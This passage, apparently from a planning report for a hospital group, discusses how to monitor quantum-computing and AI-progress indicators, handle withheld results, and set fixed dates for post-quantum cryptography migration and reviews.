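IonQ called its entry to Stage C "a significant vote of confidence" in its technology, but DARPA says the programme isn't meant to pick winners. Small changes in official wording aren't much better signals. In March the programme's director said a useful machine by 2033 "now seems likely" (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*). In October he said DARPA would "increasingly expect" one, but he gave no probability either time. As with earlier reports that someone had broken RSA, the group should spend money only after someone independent has checked the result.

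An unconfirmed result can still justify some reading. When early signs suggested that sea levels might rise faster than expected, the Dutch programme commissioned more research but left its plan unchanged.

A saturated benchmark can cause the opposite mistake by hiding further progress, so the group should choose a replacement before that happens. Dewar and colleagues allow for signposts that planners start to watch only when another has been triggered. Staff could therefore plan to begin tracking a harder test when the best score on the current one reaches 80%.

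Managers may also be tempted to raise a threshold just as the evidence reaches it, because acting is expensive. Some changes are reasonable. For example, if the attack comes to need half as many logical qubits, the qubit threshold should also fall by half. The group can allow such changes but require a written reason, and delay any increase until the next review. Reaching the old threshold before then still triggers the action.

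### When companies stop publishing

All these indicators depend on published results. Babbush and colleagues have already withheld their attack circuits, and hardware teams may also become more secretive as they approach a code-breaking machine, by choice or because a government insists. Companies that need investors will still want to announce progress, so secrecy is more likely in state programmes. Mosca and Piani asked experts about secret research, and 27% of them thought it could change the timeline by more than three years.

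Even official assessments can reach the public late or not at all. DARPA promises to share its findings with other parts of the US government, but it may not publish them. The Government Accountability Office's October 2026 report on agencies' readiness was a public version of a sensitive report from September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA.

AI companies also withhold models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company holds a model back for six months while time horizons double every four months, its private model can handle tasks 2.8 times as long as the best public model can. This gap matters little for billing, because the hospital group can't use a model that nobody sells. It matters more for security, because whoever has the model could misuse it, and its release could put several months of progress on the market in one day.

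If an indicator has no new value, the group should assume that the trend has continued. On that basis, the 80% horizon from March would have reached about 15 hours by December. Silence from a quantum laboratory is harder to interpret, because a team may stop publishing when it succeeds, fails or runs out of money.

### Actions that can't wait for a signal

Dewar and colleagues use a test to decide when to act. If planners expect a warning, they ask whether it will come early enough for them to complete the action. If they don't expect one, they ask whether they could act quickly enough after the assumption fails. If the answer is no, they should consider acting now.

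Replacing key exchange on links that carry patient records fails this test, because attackers could record the encrypted data now and decrypt it later. Replacing device signatures might pass if quantum computers grow slowly, but fails if they grow quickly or in secret. Cancelling a billing contract passes easily, provided the notice period is short and the group measures AI's performance in its own office.

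The first two therefore need dates that don't depend on any indicator. The group's plan already has them: new purchase contracts from 2027, the main links by the end of 2028 and the remaining signatures by the end of 2032. The group can bring a date forward if an indicator crosses its threshold, but a lack of news is no reason to postpone one.

Reviews need fixed dates too, and their spacing should depend on how fast the indicator changes. If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between annual reviews but only 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. If quantum machines double in size every nine months, they grow about 1.6-fold between reviews held every six months. The group could review AI every January, April, July and October, and quantum computing every January and July. For each review, it should name in advance the person who will collect the figures and the manager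 who can approve the spending.
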